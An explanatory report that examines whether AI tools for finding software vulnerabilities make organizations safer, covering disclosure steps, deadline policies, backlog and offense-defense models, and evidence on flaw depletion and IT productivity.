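# Does better AI for finding software flaws make organizations more secure?

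## The steps between finding a flaw and preventing an attack

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Nearly all large programs contain some. Until recently, finding one in well-maintained software took rare skill and a lot of time. In 2026 AI models became able to find flaws in a program's code that experts had missed for years, and often to write the attack code as well. Software makers are using such models on their own products, and attackers can use them too.

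Finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone. Somebody has to confirm it, tell the software's maker, and write and release a repair, and then every organization that runs the software has to install it. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a Carnegie Mellon University centre that mediates between researchers and software makers, lists much the same steps and divides them among a finder, a reporter, the vendor (the software's maker), sometimes a coordinator, and the deployer (the organization that uses the software). In that scheme, the finder has no part in the repair, and only the deployer can install it.

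### One flaw, followed to the end

Suppose two volunteers maintain a small open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Anyone may read its code and build it into their own programs for free. A company has built it into the payroll software it sells, and a hospital runs that software. The library reads each file's size from a label inside the file and never checks whether the label is correct. By sending in a file with a false label, an attacker can make the program write past the end of its allotted memory and, with enough care, run commands on the hospital's server.

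A security researcher finds the missing check by reading the code or having an AI tool read it. No one has to look, and a dull library can go years without anyone reading it carefully. To attack, someone must also build an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, treats finding and exploiting flaws as separate abilities and notes that an attacker needs both.

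The next step is triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. Before reporting a flaw, a careful researcher reproduces it, judges its severity and looks for an existing fix. The volunteers then repeat these checks because they have no reason to take a stranger's word. Triage stalls when the people who can do it run out of time, and a mistaken report can take as much time as a correct one.

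The finder reports the flaw privately to the volunteers. The report may not reach them if the project lists no address for security reports, or if the only person who read that mailbox has left. A finder who gets no reply can pass the case to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC.

Repair means that the maker or maintainer writes, tests and releases a fix. Here the fix is a few lines of code that compare the label with the file's real size. But the new check may break another program that relied on the old behaviour, and a fix that stops one exploit may not stop the next. In one test in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a defender's patch blocked the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and got round it.

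The release can help attackers, because the old and new code are both public and comparing them shows where the flaw was. Meanwhile, the payroll company has to notice the new version, rebuild its own product with it, test that product and release an update. The hospital has nothing to install until then.

The hospital's staff have to install the update on their own server, perhaps after a trial run and on a night when payroll can go offline. Until they do, the hospital is no safer than it was before the researcher found the flaw, and probably less safe, because the flaw is now public. Even after that, the update prevents an attack only if somebody sends the hospital a malicious file, the server rejects it, and the sender has no other way in. The hospital may never notice that this happened.

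### Four counts and one definition

Flaws found, flaws repaired, fixes installed and attacks prevented are separate quantities that people often confuse. A company that announces it has found a thousand flaws has reported only the first. In the payroll case, using invented numbers, one flaw requires repairs to two products, the library and the payroll software. If 4,000 organizations run the payroll software and 2,500 of them update within a month, 2,500 have installed the fix and 1,500 are still vulnerable. If criminals then send the file to twelve of the 4,000, and seven of those twelve have updated, the whole effort has prevented at most seven attacks.

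Public records can mislead in the same way. When a flaw becomes public, it usually receives a CVE, an identifier with a record attached, so that people can refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) tell the bodies that assign identifiers to do so whether or not a fix exists, and to use a single identifier for all products that share the faulty code. The library and the payroll software would therefore share one CVE, which would exist even if nobody ever repaired either of them.

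The meaning of "zero-day" also varies. In the strict sense, it is a flaw that attackers are already exploiting when it becomes public. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, similarly uses it for a flaw that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, use it for any undiscovered flaw, so a headline about hundreds of zero-days may not refer to any attacks.

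The hospital cares about defender advantage, meaning fewer successful attacks than there would have been without AI, after counting attackers' own use of it. Suppose 100 attacks would have succeeded in a year without AI. If defenders' AI stops 30 of them and attackers' AI adds 20 new ones, then 90 succeed and defenders have gained. If attackers' AI adds 40, then 110 succeed and defenders have lost ground, even though their tools stopped 30 attacks.

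### Private warnings and the 90-day window

Publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers, but keeping it secret for ever lets a slow maker do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The finder warns the maker in private, sets a deadline, and publishes when the deadline passes or some time after the fix comes out. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI company's programme for finding flaws in important software, describes the convention as 90 days from discovery, or around 45 days after the patch if the patch comes early. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allowed 90 days for the repair and 30 more for users to install it. Willis (2025) kept that timetable but added a public notice, about a week after each report, naming the product and the date of the deadline.

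Vendors are getting less time to fix flaws before they are made public. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish 90 days after its report whether or not a fix was out, with no extra 30 days. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, sets limits of 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. It keeps a seven-day limit for flaws under active attack and allows negotiation over software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

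According to Anthropic, the old disclosure window was based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that a second party was unlikely to find the same flaw while the maker worked on it. Models now help write fixes, and Anthropic reports that independent rediscovery is becoming more common. Silvanovich adds that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding details for a month after release gives users a false sense of secrecy. The two policies differ here, since Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

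Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. Software makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to flaws that were public but not yet fixed, and that their staff would fix flaws with deadlines before more serious problems. Some makers might give up on meeting the deadline, which is why Project Zero is shortening it in stages. A shorter deadline can speed up a company that has engineers to reassign, but it does not give the two volunteers more time.

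### Where the work piles up

The payroll company, the volunteers and the hospital get stuck at different steps. A maker with paid staff and its own product can find, triage and repair flaws and release the fixes itself, but it runs short of engineers' time, which it must take from other work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned other teams that they might need to "reprioritize everything else". Firefox is open source, like the volunteers' library; the difference is that Mozilla has paid staff.

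Volunteers run short of time much sooner. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) cites a November 2024 survey of more than 400 open-source maintainers by Tidelift, a software security company. Six in ten called themselves unpaid hobbyists, and over a third had considered quitting. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), maintainers describe large numbers of AI-written reports that lack detail or describe no real error. Good reports take time too, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly because they needed longer to design patches. Paying maintainers would probably help. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that pattern, though paid maintainers may also be looking after larger projects.

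The hospital cannot repair the software itself. It has to wait for an update and then find the staff, a test machine and a quiet hour to apply it. According to a practice guide from NIST, the US standards agency, organizations fall behind because patching takes resources and can interrupt service, and because many struggle to decide which patches come first or to test them beforehand. NIST's *Final Publications on Enterprise Patch Management Released* (2022) adds that the managers who own a business process and the staff who secure it often disagree about the value of prompt patching. When software makers find flaws faster, these organizations have more updates to apply. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told all organizations to prepare for this increase, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

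### What the AI tools do

Current AI tools help at several of these steps. Some search existing code for flaws. In the set-up that Carlini and colleagues used, the model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold a flaw. Separate copies of the model then examine the files, starting with the likeliest. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report with a working demonstration. A final copy judges whether the report is real and worth attention. Other tools comment on new code during review. Some propose fixes, as Anthropic's Claude Security does after it scans a company's code. In organizations that use the software, AI also sorts the alerts from monitoring software so that staff see the likely attacks first. None of these tools installs the updates on those organizations' servers.

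### The case for optimism and the case for doubt

Optimists argue that software makers have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it and repair what they find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the strongest version of this argument, after the company fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It argues that attackers used to benefit from the gap between what machines and gifted people could find, because attackers could spend months of expensive labour on one flaw while defenders had to cover everything. If machines can find everything a person can, all discoveries become cheap and that advantage shrinks. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite". Carlini and colleagues make a similar forecast by comparing AI to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software and watch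 for crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The team expects defenders to gain in the long run but concedes that attackers could gain first.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla, provided that defenders can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition better than most software because Mozilla employs the people who repair it and the browser can update itself. The payroll software does not come close to meeting it. Owning the software also gives defenders less of an advantage than it may seem, because anyone can read open-source code, and Carlini and colleagues report that their model could work on closed products by reverse-engineering them.

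Doubters point to the steps after discovery. By May 2026 even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in what its models can find, was reporting that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, identifies the same bottleneck and thinks it is worst in open source, where reports can multiply at machine speed without a matching increase in maintainers. The simulations in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) also suggest that faster discovery alone is not enough.

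Defenders have a backlog of flaws that they have found but whose fixes are not yet written or installed. The backlog does little harm if it stays secret and nobody else can find the same flaws, but if attackers' models can find them, every week of delay is a week of exposure. The rise in rediscovery suggests that they can. Mozilla's argument that defects are finite also assumes that the program changes little. But developers keep adding code, and Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-assisted programming could make software too complicated for people to understand.

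The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes another handicap for defenders. Unlike attackers, hospitals, power companies and similar organizations need tools they can rely on, but there is no standard method for checking the quality of AI security tools.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate what would happen if, for example, finding flaws sped up tenfold and repairing them did not. The results are only as accurate as the assumed rates. Controlled experiments can establish cause and effect, but only for a set task, such as whether a programmer with an AI assistant repairs a planted flaw sooner. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, can also misstate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues note that scores are too high if the model saw the test material in training, and too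 low if the testers fail to draw out its full ability.

Researchers can use disclosure records to count the flaws found and, with more effort, the flaws repaired. The records lag because finders keep flaws secret while makers work on fixes. They also omit flaws that makers fix without announcing them, and the CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which excludes most software that companies write for their own use.

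Breach and attack data come closest to measuring what organizations care about, but they are the hardest to interpret. They cover only the attacks that somebody noticed, so a rise may mean better detection. They also rarely show whether AI played a part.

Studies of earlier technology fill some of the gap. Economists have followed companies that bought computers, and medical researchers have followed hospitals that installed electronic records or software that warns doctors about a prescription. Many of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that got the technology with the change in a group that did not. They can show whether a capable tool improved results on its own or only after people changed how they worked. They cannot provide an estimate of the effect on security, because attackers can use the same AI tools as defenders, and hospitals installing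 records systems faced no such opponent.

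## Models of how faster finding affects security

How much an organization gains from finding flaws faster depends on how quickly it can repair them, how many its software already contains, how fast programmers add new ones, and how much faster attackers become. Few organizations know these numbers, but researchers can vary them in a model and see which ones affect the result. The simplest models leave attackers out and calculate only how many more flaws an organization repairs when it finds more.

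### Ten times the findings, a quarter more repairs

Economists have a standard formula for a process that needs two inputs at once, the constant-elasticity production function. It turns the amounts of the inputs into an amount of output. One number in it, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well extra supplies of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Write F for finding and R for repair, and set both to 1 for the period before AI. The output of repaired flaws, Y, compared with that period, is then

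Y = [a × F^r + (1 − a) × R^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) / s

The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of finding, and s is the elasticity of substitution between finding and repair. When s is well above 1, plenty of finding compensates for scarce repair. As s approaches 0, output falls to the smaller of F and R, and extra findings add nothing without extra repair. Economists call a step that limits output in this way a weak link.

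Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software developers who use AI coding tools. The figure for repairing flaws may differ, but 0.25 is a reasonable starting point. With s = 0.25, r is −3. If finding and repair have equal weights, and finding increases tenfold while repair stays the same, the bracket equals 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5, or 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.26, so output rises by about 26%.

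Most of that gain comes early, since doubling the amount of finding already raises output by 21%. Even unlimited finding would multiply output only by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, which is almost exactly what a tenfold speed-up achieves. Beyond that point, only more repair can raise output appreciably. Adding 10% to repair raised output by less than 5% before the speed-up and raises it by almost 10% afterwards. Because output is also larger by then, the same addition to repair produces nearly three times as many extra fixes as before.

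Later steps shrink the gain further. If installation is another step with the same weights and elasticity, the 26% rise in repairs becomes a 10% rise in installed fixes. Demirer and colleagues prove that this shrinkage is general, and that an improvement adds more to final output the closer it is to the end of the chain. In the example, speeding up installation tenfold would raise installed fixes by 26%, compared with 10% for the same speed-up in finding.

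The 26% gain depends heavily on the assumed elasticity and the weight given to finding. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in finding raises output by 82%, and with an elasticity of 1 it more than triples output. If the elasticity stays at 0.25, the gain is 71% when finding has a weight of 0.8 and 8% when it has a weight of 0.2. The gain has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, but that ceiling can be high.

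A more serious worry is the assumption that repair capacity stays constant. Demirer and colleagues hold later effort fixed to keep the algebra simple, and they acknowledge that developers would shift their time. Firms also reorganize over years, which is why economists describe the returns on some new technologies as a J-curve, poor at first and better later. Some evidence suggests that repair capacity does adjust. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related program. At Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, which is hard to reconcile with a repair team of constant size. This may not mean that findings attract repairers, because a project that happens to have more developers will also fix more. The reports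 also arrived at a human pace, so they don't show whether repair could keep up with a tenfold jump in findings.

### A backlog that clears and one that does not

The production function does not account for time. A finding that nobody repairs adds nothing to output, whereas in a real company it waits in a backlog. Faghani's queue model, in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, tracks that backlog. It begins with a latent pool of flaws in an organization's software that its defenders have not found. Programmers add flaws to the pool, and defenders find a certain fraction of it each month. Some flaws disappear unnoticed when developers rewrite or retire the code. A share of the found flaws needs repair and joins the backlog, and the repair team fixes up to a set number each month. AI multiplies the fraction found by a factor k.

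The backlog grows when more flaws join it in a month than the team can repair. That happens once k exceeds what Faghani calls the critical acceleration factor:

critical k = repairs per month ÷ (share needing repair × fraction found per month × latent flaws)

A hypothetical company's software has 1,000 latent flaws, and its programmers add 10 a month. Without AI, its defenders find 1% of the flaws a month, or 10, so the total stays constant. Half of the flaws found need repair. The rest don't, for example because no attacker could reach the faulty code. The team can repair 20 flaws a month but receives only 5, so it has spare capacity. The critical factor, the speedup in finding that would use up that capacity, is 20 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000), or 4.

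If AI makes finding five times faster, the backlog peaks at about 14 flaws, which is a minor problem. If AI makes it ten times faster, flaws initially enter the queue at 50 a month.

| Month | Latent flaws | Found per month | Backlog | Flaws needing repair, found or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| 6 | 594 | 59 | 113 | 410 |
| 11 | 400 | 40 | 135 | 335 |
| 18 | 249 | 25 | 106 | 230 |
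| 24 | 182 | 18 | 49 | 140 |
| 28 | 155 | 15 | 3 | 80 |
| 36 | 125 | 12 | 0 | 62 |

The backlog peaks near 135 in month 11 and clears around month 28, without any new repairers. Fewer flaws arrive for repair as the latent pool shrinks towards 100, because at that level even the faster search finds only the 10 a month that programmers add. So in the long run, the speed of finding does not affect the number of flaws that arrive for repair, which settles at half of the new ones, or five a month. If AI found all 1,000 flaws on the first day, 500 would join the queue, and the team would still clear them in under three years.

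If the repair team's capacity doubles to 40 a month, the backlog peaks at about 12 and disappears in roughly five months.

A backlog becomes permanent only if programmers add flaws faster than the team can repair the ones that matter. For this company, the threshold is 40 new flaws a month. If AI-assisted programming raises the number of new flaws from 10 to 50 a month and finding is ten times faster, at least 25 flaws a month will need repair indefinitely. The backlog reaches about 235 after one year and nearly 350 after two, and it keeps growing. Slower finding would only delay this. Without AI search, the team would not fall behind for more than eleven years, because the extra flaws would first accumulate undiscovered in the latent pool.

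Faghani draws the same distinction between a temporary shock, as faster finding works through the stock of old flaws, and a lasting minimum of work, which depends on how quickly new flaws appear. The distinction matters for policy because a company facing the shock needs temporary help or patience, while one facing the lasting work needs a bigger repair team or better programmers.

The last column of the table shows the number of unrepaired flaws, found or not, which falls from the start. In month 11, when the backlog is largest, the company has 335 unrepaired flaws, down from 500 before it adopted AI. The backlog consists of flaws that were already in the code, so it makes the company less safe only if attackers can find them more easily on the company's list than in the code.

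Faghani assumes in his simulation that attackers can get in only through flaws that defenders have found but not yet repaired, so undiscovered flaws do no harm. Under that assumption, faster finding with unchanged repair can only increase risk, so his result that it does is weak evidence about the real world. The assumption fits the hospital in the payroll example fairly well, because the fixes it hasn't installed are for flaws that are already public. It fits a software maker with a private list of flaws much less well, because attackers searching the same code could find flaws that the maker hasn't.

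### What overload does to triage and to networks

Too many findings can also make defenders worse at choosing. In Faghani's model, triage quality is 1 as long as the team can keep up, and it falls once arrivals exceed triage capacity:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + g × (arrivals ÷ capacity − 1))

The number g measures how badly the team copes with overload. Suppose the company can triage 25 findings a month and g is 1. When 50 arrive, quality falls by half. Faghani divides exposure by quality, so each waiting flaw counts as twice as dangerous, on the reasoning that a serious flaw now waits behind trivial ones. He offers no data for the formula, though he reports that other curves with the same general shape behaved similarly in early checks.

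The formula probably understates the problem, because Faghani counts only the findings that turn out to need repair, and someone has to check the others before dismissing them. In the worked case, 100 findings a month need checking rather than 50, and quality would fall to one quarter. Pesoli makes this point in terms of money, distinguishing a candidate report, which is only a suspicion, from a validated finding. The cost of a validated finding is the cost of generating and checking all the candidates, divided by the number that prove real. Suppose each candidate costs $20 to generate and $100 of a person's time to check, and one in four is real. A validated finding then costs $480. If generating candidates became free, it would still cost $400.

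Faghani adds that speed also affects how long a known flaw stays exposed. If a repair takes 40 days and attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the flaw is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days and the repair still takes 40, the flaw is exposed for 37 days, nearly four times as long.

An attacker who breaks into one machine can often move to others, so Faghani simulated networks of 260 connected systems over 70 time steps. He varied k from 1 to 10 and tried several network shapes, including one in which a few hubs have most of the connections. In the hub network, with finding eight times faster, he compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which restricts the connections between systems so that a break-in spreads less easily. The segmentation weakened every connection by 60%.

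Doubled repair worked better than segmentation. Overall risk, measured with more weight on important systems, was 0.657 with doubled repair and 0.828 with segmentation. Applying both brought it to 0.623, little better than doubled repair alone. The paper's abstract states that segmentation can reduce the spread more effectively than faster repair in such networks, but its results table shows the reverse for the case it tested.

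This is probably because, in the model's equations, a system's susceptibility to its neighbours rises steeply with the first few unrepaired flaws and then levels off. At the average backlogs in the simulation, doubling repair cuts susceptibility by roughly 57%, nearly as much as segmentation weakens the connections. Repair also closes the ways in from outside, which segmentation does not affect. In an organization with a much larger backlog, removing a few flaws would barely change susceptibility, and segmentation could well work better. All the inputs are synthetic, as Faghani acknowledges, so the simulation is better for seeing how the mechanisms interact than for choosing between remedies.

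### When attackers speed up too

Defenders want to know whether AI will help them more than it helps their opponents. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. Say a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D of them, also at random. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D) ÷ N, so the attacker can expect to hold this many that the defender does not know about:

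A × (N − D) ÷ N

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of a program's 100 flaws at random, the attacker holds, on average, nine that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the defender misses most of what the attacker finds. Later the defender has found nearly all of the flaws, so it misses few of those the attacker finds.

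The same tenfold speed-up can therefore have opposite effects. If the attacker and defender each go from finding 4 flaws to finding 40, the attacker's private stock grows from about 4 to 24, but if each goes from 10 to 100, it falls to zero. The model is consistent with both the optimistic view that defenders will win in the end and the pessimistic view that the transition will be dangerous, but it does not predict when the turning point will come.

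Garfinkel and Dafoe make the simplifying assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. Anthropic's report that independent rediscovery is becoming more common is some evidence of such overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear. They argue that, in the long run, defence has a decisive advantage if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones arrive.

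The model also assumes that a flaw does no damage once the defender has found it, which amounts to instant repair and installation. Suppose instead that defenders fix only half of what they find before attackers can use it. The attacker's stock is then A × (1 − 0.5 × D ÷ N). With 100 flaws and equal effort, the stock is 37.5 when each side finds 50 flaws, and 50 when each finds all 100. It keeps growing as both sides find more, so the eventual decline that favours the defender never happens. That decline returns only if defenders repair and install fixes for more than half of the flaws they find.

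Some defenders may not speed up at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this reasoning to trailing-edge organizations, which lag behind in security. In the formula, if the defender still finds 10 flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10 to finding 100, the attacker's private stock rises from nine to 90.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines a patching queue with a race between defenders and attackers. In the model, new flaws appear at a steady rate. Defenders take a random time to find each one and then put it in a queue for patching. Meanwhile, attackers gather around the flaw. Some arrive independently, those already there attract others, and each one leaves after using the flaw. Apart from independent arrivals, the crowd grows at the rate at which attackers attract newcomers minus the rate at which they leave.

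The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the rate at which defenders find flaws and their effective patching rate both exceed the attackers' growth rate. The effective patching rate is the number of flaws defenders can patch in each period minus the number of new ones that appear. In the numerical example, attackers grow at 0.15, finding runs at 0.25 and effective patching at 0.20, and attackers exploit a flaw 34 times on average before it is patched. If AI doubles the defenders' finding rate and patching capacity, and also doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, attacker growth rises to 0.55, effective patching to 1.20 and finding to 0.50. Because finding is now slower than attacker growth, the average becomes infinite.

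The average number of attacks per flaw is infinite in this model because rare flaws with very long delays attract so many that the average never settles. Each flaw still attracts a finite number. Another version of the model assumes that attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, which is probably more realistic and makes the average finite.

The model's result depends heavily on which rates AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues left the rate at which each attacker uses the flaw and leaves at 0.25, which is why doubling the other attacker rates more than tripled growth. If that rate also doubles, their formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. If every rate in the model doubles, including the rate at which new flaws appear, the result is 34 again, because the same events happen twice as fast. The 6.6 figure is low because the model's attackers leave after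 one use, though criminals with a working exploit have little reason to do so.

The result about dividing a budget is more robust, because it holds for any pattern of attacker behaviour that does not depend on how long the flaw lasts. A defender who divides a fixed budget between finding speed and patching speed does best when the finding rate equals the effective patching rate. With a budget of 0.7 and new flaws appearing at 0.3, that means 0.2 for finding and 0.5 for patching. Patching gets the larger share because it also has to keep up with new flaws. Finding can still be the bottleneck, as in a hospital that has no way of spotting its outdated machines, and this is in tension with the weak-link argument that all the pressure has moved to repair.

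Attackers can move very fast once a flaw is public. Cosandal and colleagues cite a reported 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, software for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, ran code on a victim's machine in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Finding more flaws would not have helped those victims, because the flaws used against them were already known.

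### Whether flaws run out

All the hopeful results so far depend on depletion, meaning that finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer to find. Both the latent pool in the worked case and the stock of N flaws in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shrink. If real programs contain so many flaws that removing a few hundred makes no difference, the initial surge of findings will continue.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found little sign that finding flaws depletes the supply of them. He used a public US index of vulnerabilities from May 2003 to test whether the rate of discovery in a program falls as the program ages. He found no statistically clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline. On the reading of the data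 most favourable to depletion, half of the flaws would surface in about two and a half years, but he could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

Rescorla concluded that disclosing flaws might do more harm than good. If a researcher publishes a flaw, attackers use it against everyone who is slow to patch. If the researcher keeps quiet, harm follows only if an attacker finds the same flaw, in which case there is a period of secret attacks followed by the public ones. Disclosure therefore pays only if

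chance of rediscovery × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

If a flaw has a 10% chance of rediscovery, the secret attacks would have to do nine times as much damage as the public ones to justify disclosure. If the chance is 80%, a quarter as much damage would be enough. AI probably raises the chance of rediscovery, so Rescorla's inequality now makes a stronger case for finding and disclosing flaws, although he is one of the best-known sceptics of doing so. Installing patches faster also strengthens the case because it reduces the damage from public attacks, and Rescorla recommended automatic patching for that reason.

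In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give priority to security. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years. To work out when each flaw entered the software, they examined the old source code, whereas Rescorla had relied on a database. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the first release studied, and reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about 68% of the flaws in that first release had been found by the end of the period.

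That is good evidence of depletion, with two reservations. Nobody recorded how many people were looking for flaws, so some of the fall may be due to fewer people looking. The researchers also counted some batches of related flaws as one, which they concede could make the decline look steeper. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline from a smaller set of OpenBSD data, but Ozment later added a note saying that depletion starts later and goes more slowly. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became more secure over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

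The two sides disagree more about whether the decline is real than about its speed. In Rescorla's best case, half the flaws are found in two and a half years. In OpenBSD, half of the old flaws that were found had gone unnoticed for at least 2.6 years, and the true figure is probably longer because some had still not been found by the end of the study. A half-life of 2.6 years would mean finding about 2% of the pool each month, twice the rate in the worked case. At ten times that speed, half the pool would be gone in about three months. AI could therefore deplete the pool quickly even though people have depleted it slowly, provided the AI finds the same kinds of flaw and developers do not replace them.

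The second proviso is less certain than the first. OpenBSD is a favourable example because at least 61% of its code did not change during the study. In a program that developers rewrite every few months, the supply of flaws depends mainly on what they add. Shi and colleagues' finding about newer code gives little reason to expect that supply to shrink by itself.

### Predictions that data could refute

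A temporary backlog and a permanent one look the same in the first year, because both begin with a surge of findings and a growing list of unfixed flaws. The clearest difference should be in monthly findings when a company keeps using the same tool with the same budget. In the worked case, where the surge is temporary, findings drop from 100 a month to 40 by month 11 and 18 by month 24. If AI-assisted programming adds 50 flaws a month instead, findings never fall below 50. A company that saw no decline after two years of steady searching would have good reason to conclude that its backlog is not temporary.

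The age of the flaws is a second clue. As the pool of existing flaws shrinks, more of the findings should come from recent code. In the temporary case, the share of newly found flaws that date from before the AI arrived falls from about 83% in month 11 to half in month 24 and about a fifth in month 36. If old flaws still dominate after several years of intensive searching, the pool was much larger than assumed, or the search is reaching only a small part of it.

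Better models could make both tests unreliable. In practice, the latent pool includes only flaws that existing tools can find, so a stronger model enlarges it. Suppose each year's new model makes another 500 old flaws findable in the company's software. That adds roughly 42 a month to the 10 that programmers introduce. Half of the total, about 26 a month, would need repair, but the team can repair only 20. The backlog would last as long as the models kept improving, even if programmers' code got no worse. A company testing for depletion therefore has to compare results from the same model over time, or at least record which model found each flaw.

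Rediscovery offers a way to estimate whether a software maker has passed Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point. If two searchers work independently, the share of one searcher's flaws that the other also found is an estimate of the share of all flaws the other has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If a finder reports 100 flaws and the maker already knew about 60 of them, the finder could infer that the maker has found about 60% of the total, which is past the halfway mark. However, similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, so the true share could be much lower. The estimate is more believable when the second searcher uses a different kind of tool.

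The weak-link ceiling is the easiest to test. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 and the same repair staff, finding more flaws should raise the number of repairs by at most 26%. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single Firefox release suggest that a determined software maker can exceed that limit, presumably by moving engineers to repairs or by using AI for them as well. If so, Mozilla's repair capacity was not fixed, and its example does not show whether the weak-link formula holds for organizations that cannot increase theirs, such as the two volunteers.

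Most of the evidence that would show whether a backlog is temporary or permanent is inside companies. Counts of new CVEs mix many products, tools and levels of effort, and they do not show when each flaw entered the code. Ozment and Schechter had to go through old versions of the OpenBSD source by hand to find those dates.

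## Firm and industry studies of computers and productivity

In models of vulnerability backlogs, one step usually gets faster while the rest of the organization stays the same. But firms that buy a powerful new tool can also retrain staff, redesign jobs and move people to whichever step has become too slow. Economists have decades of evidence, mostly from the spread of computers, on how long these changes take and how much of the tool's benefit depends on them.

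### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

Productivity is output per unit of input, most simply the value of goods and services produced per hour of work. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had spent heavily on information technology (IT) through the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity had barely risen, which economists called the productivity paradox.

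*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) cites figures showing that American output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006. In Europe, where firms could buy the same computers at similar prices, growth fell from 2.3% to 1.4% over the same periods. Researchers therefore had to explain why the gains took so long and why only some buyers got them.

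In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David (1990), an economic historian, compared computers with electric power, which he saw as a precedent for the delay. According to a column on the history site HNN that retells the story, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity made business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through belts, so builders stacked the floors around it. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the belts. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread out on one floor, with the machines in the order of the work, and managers could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

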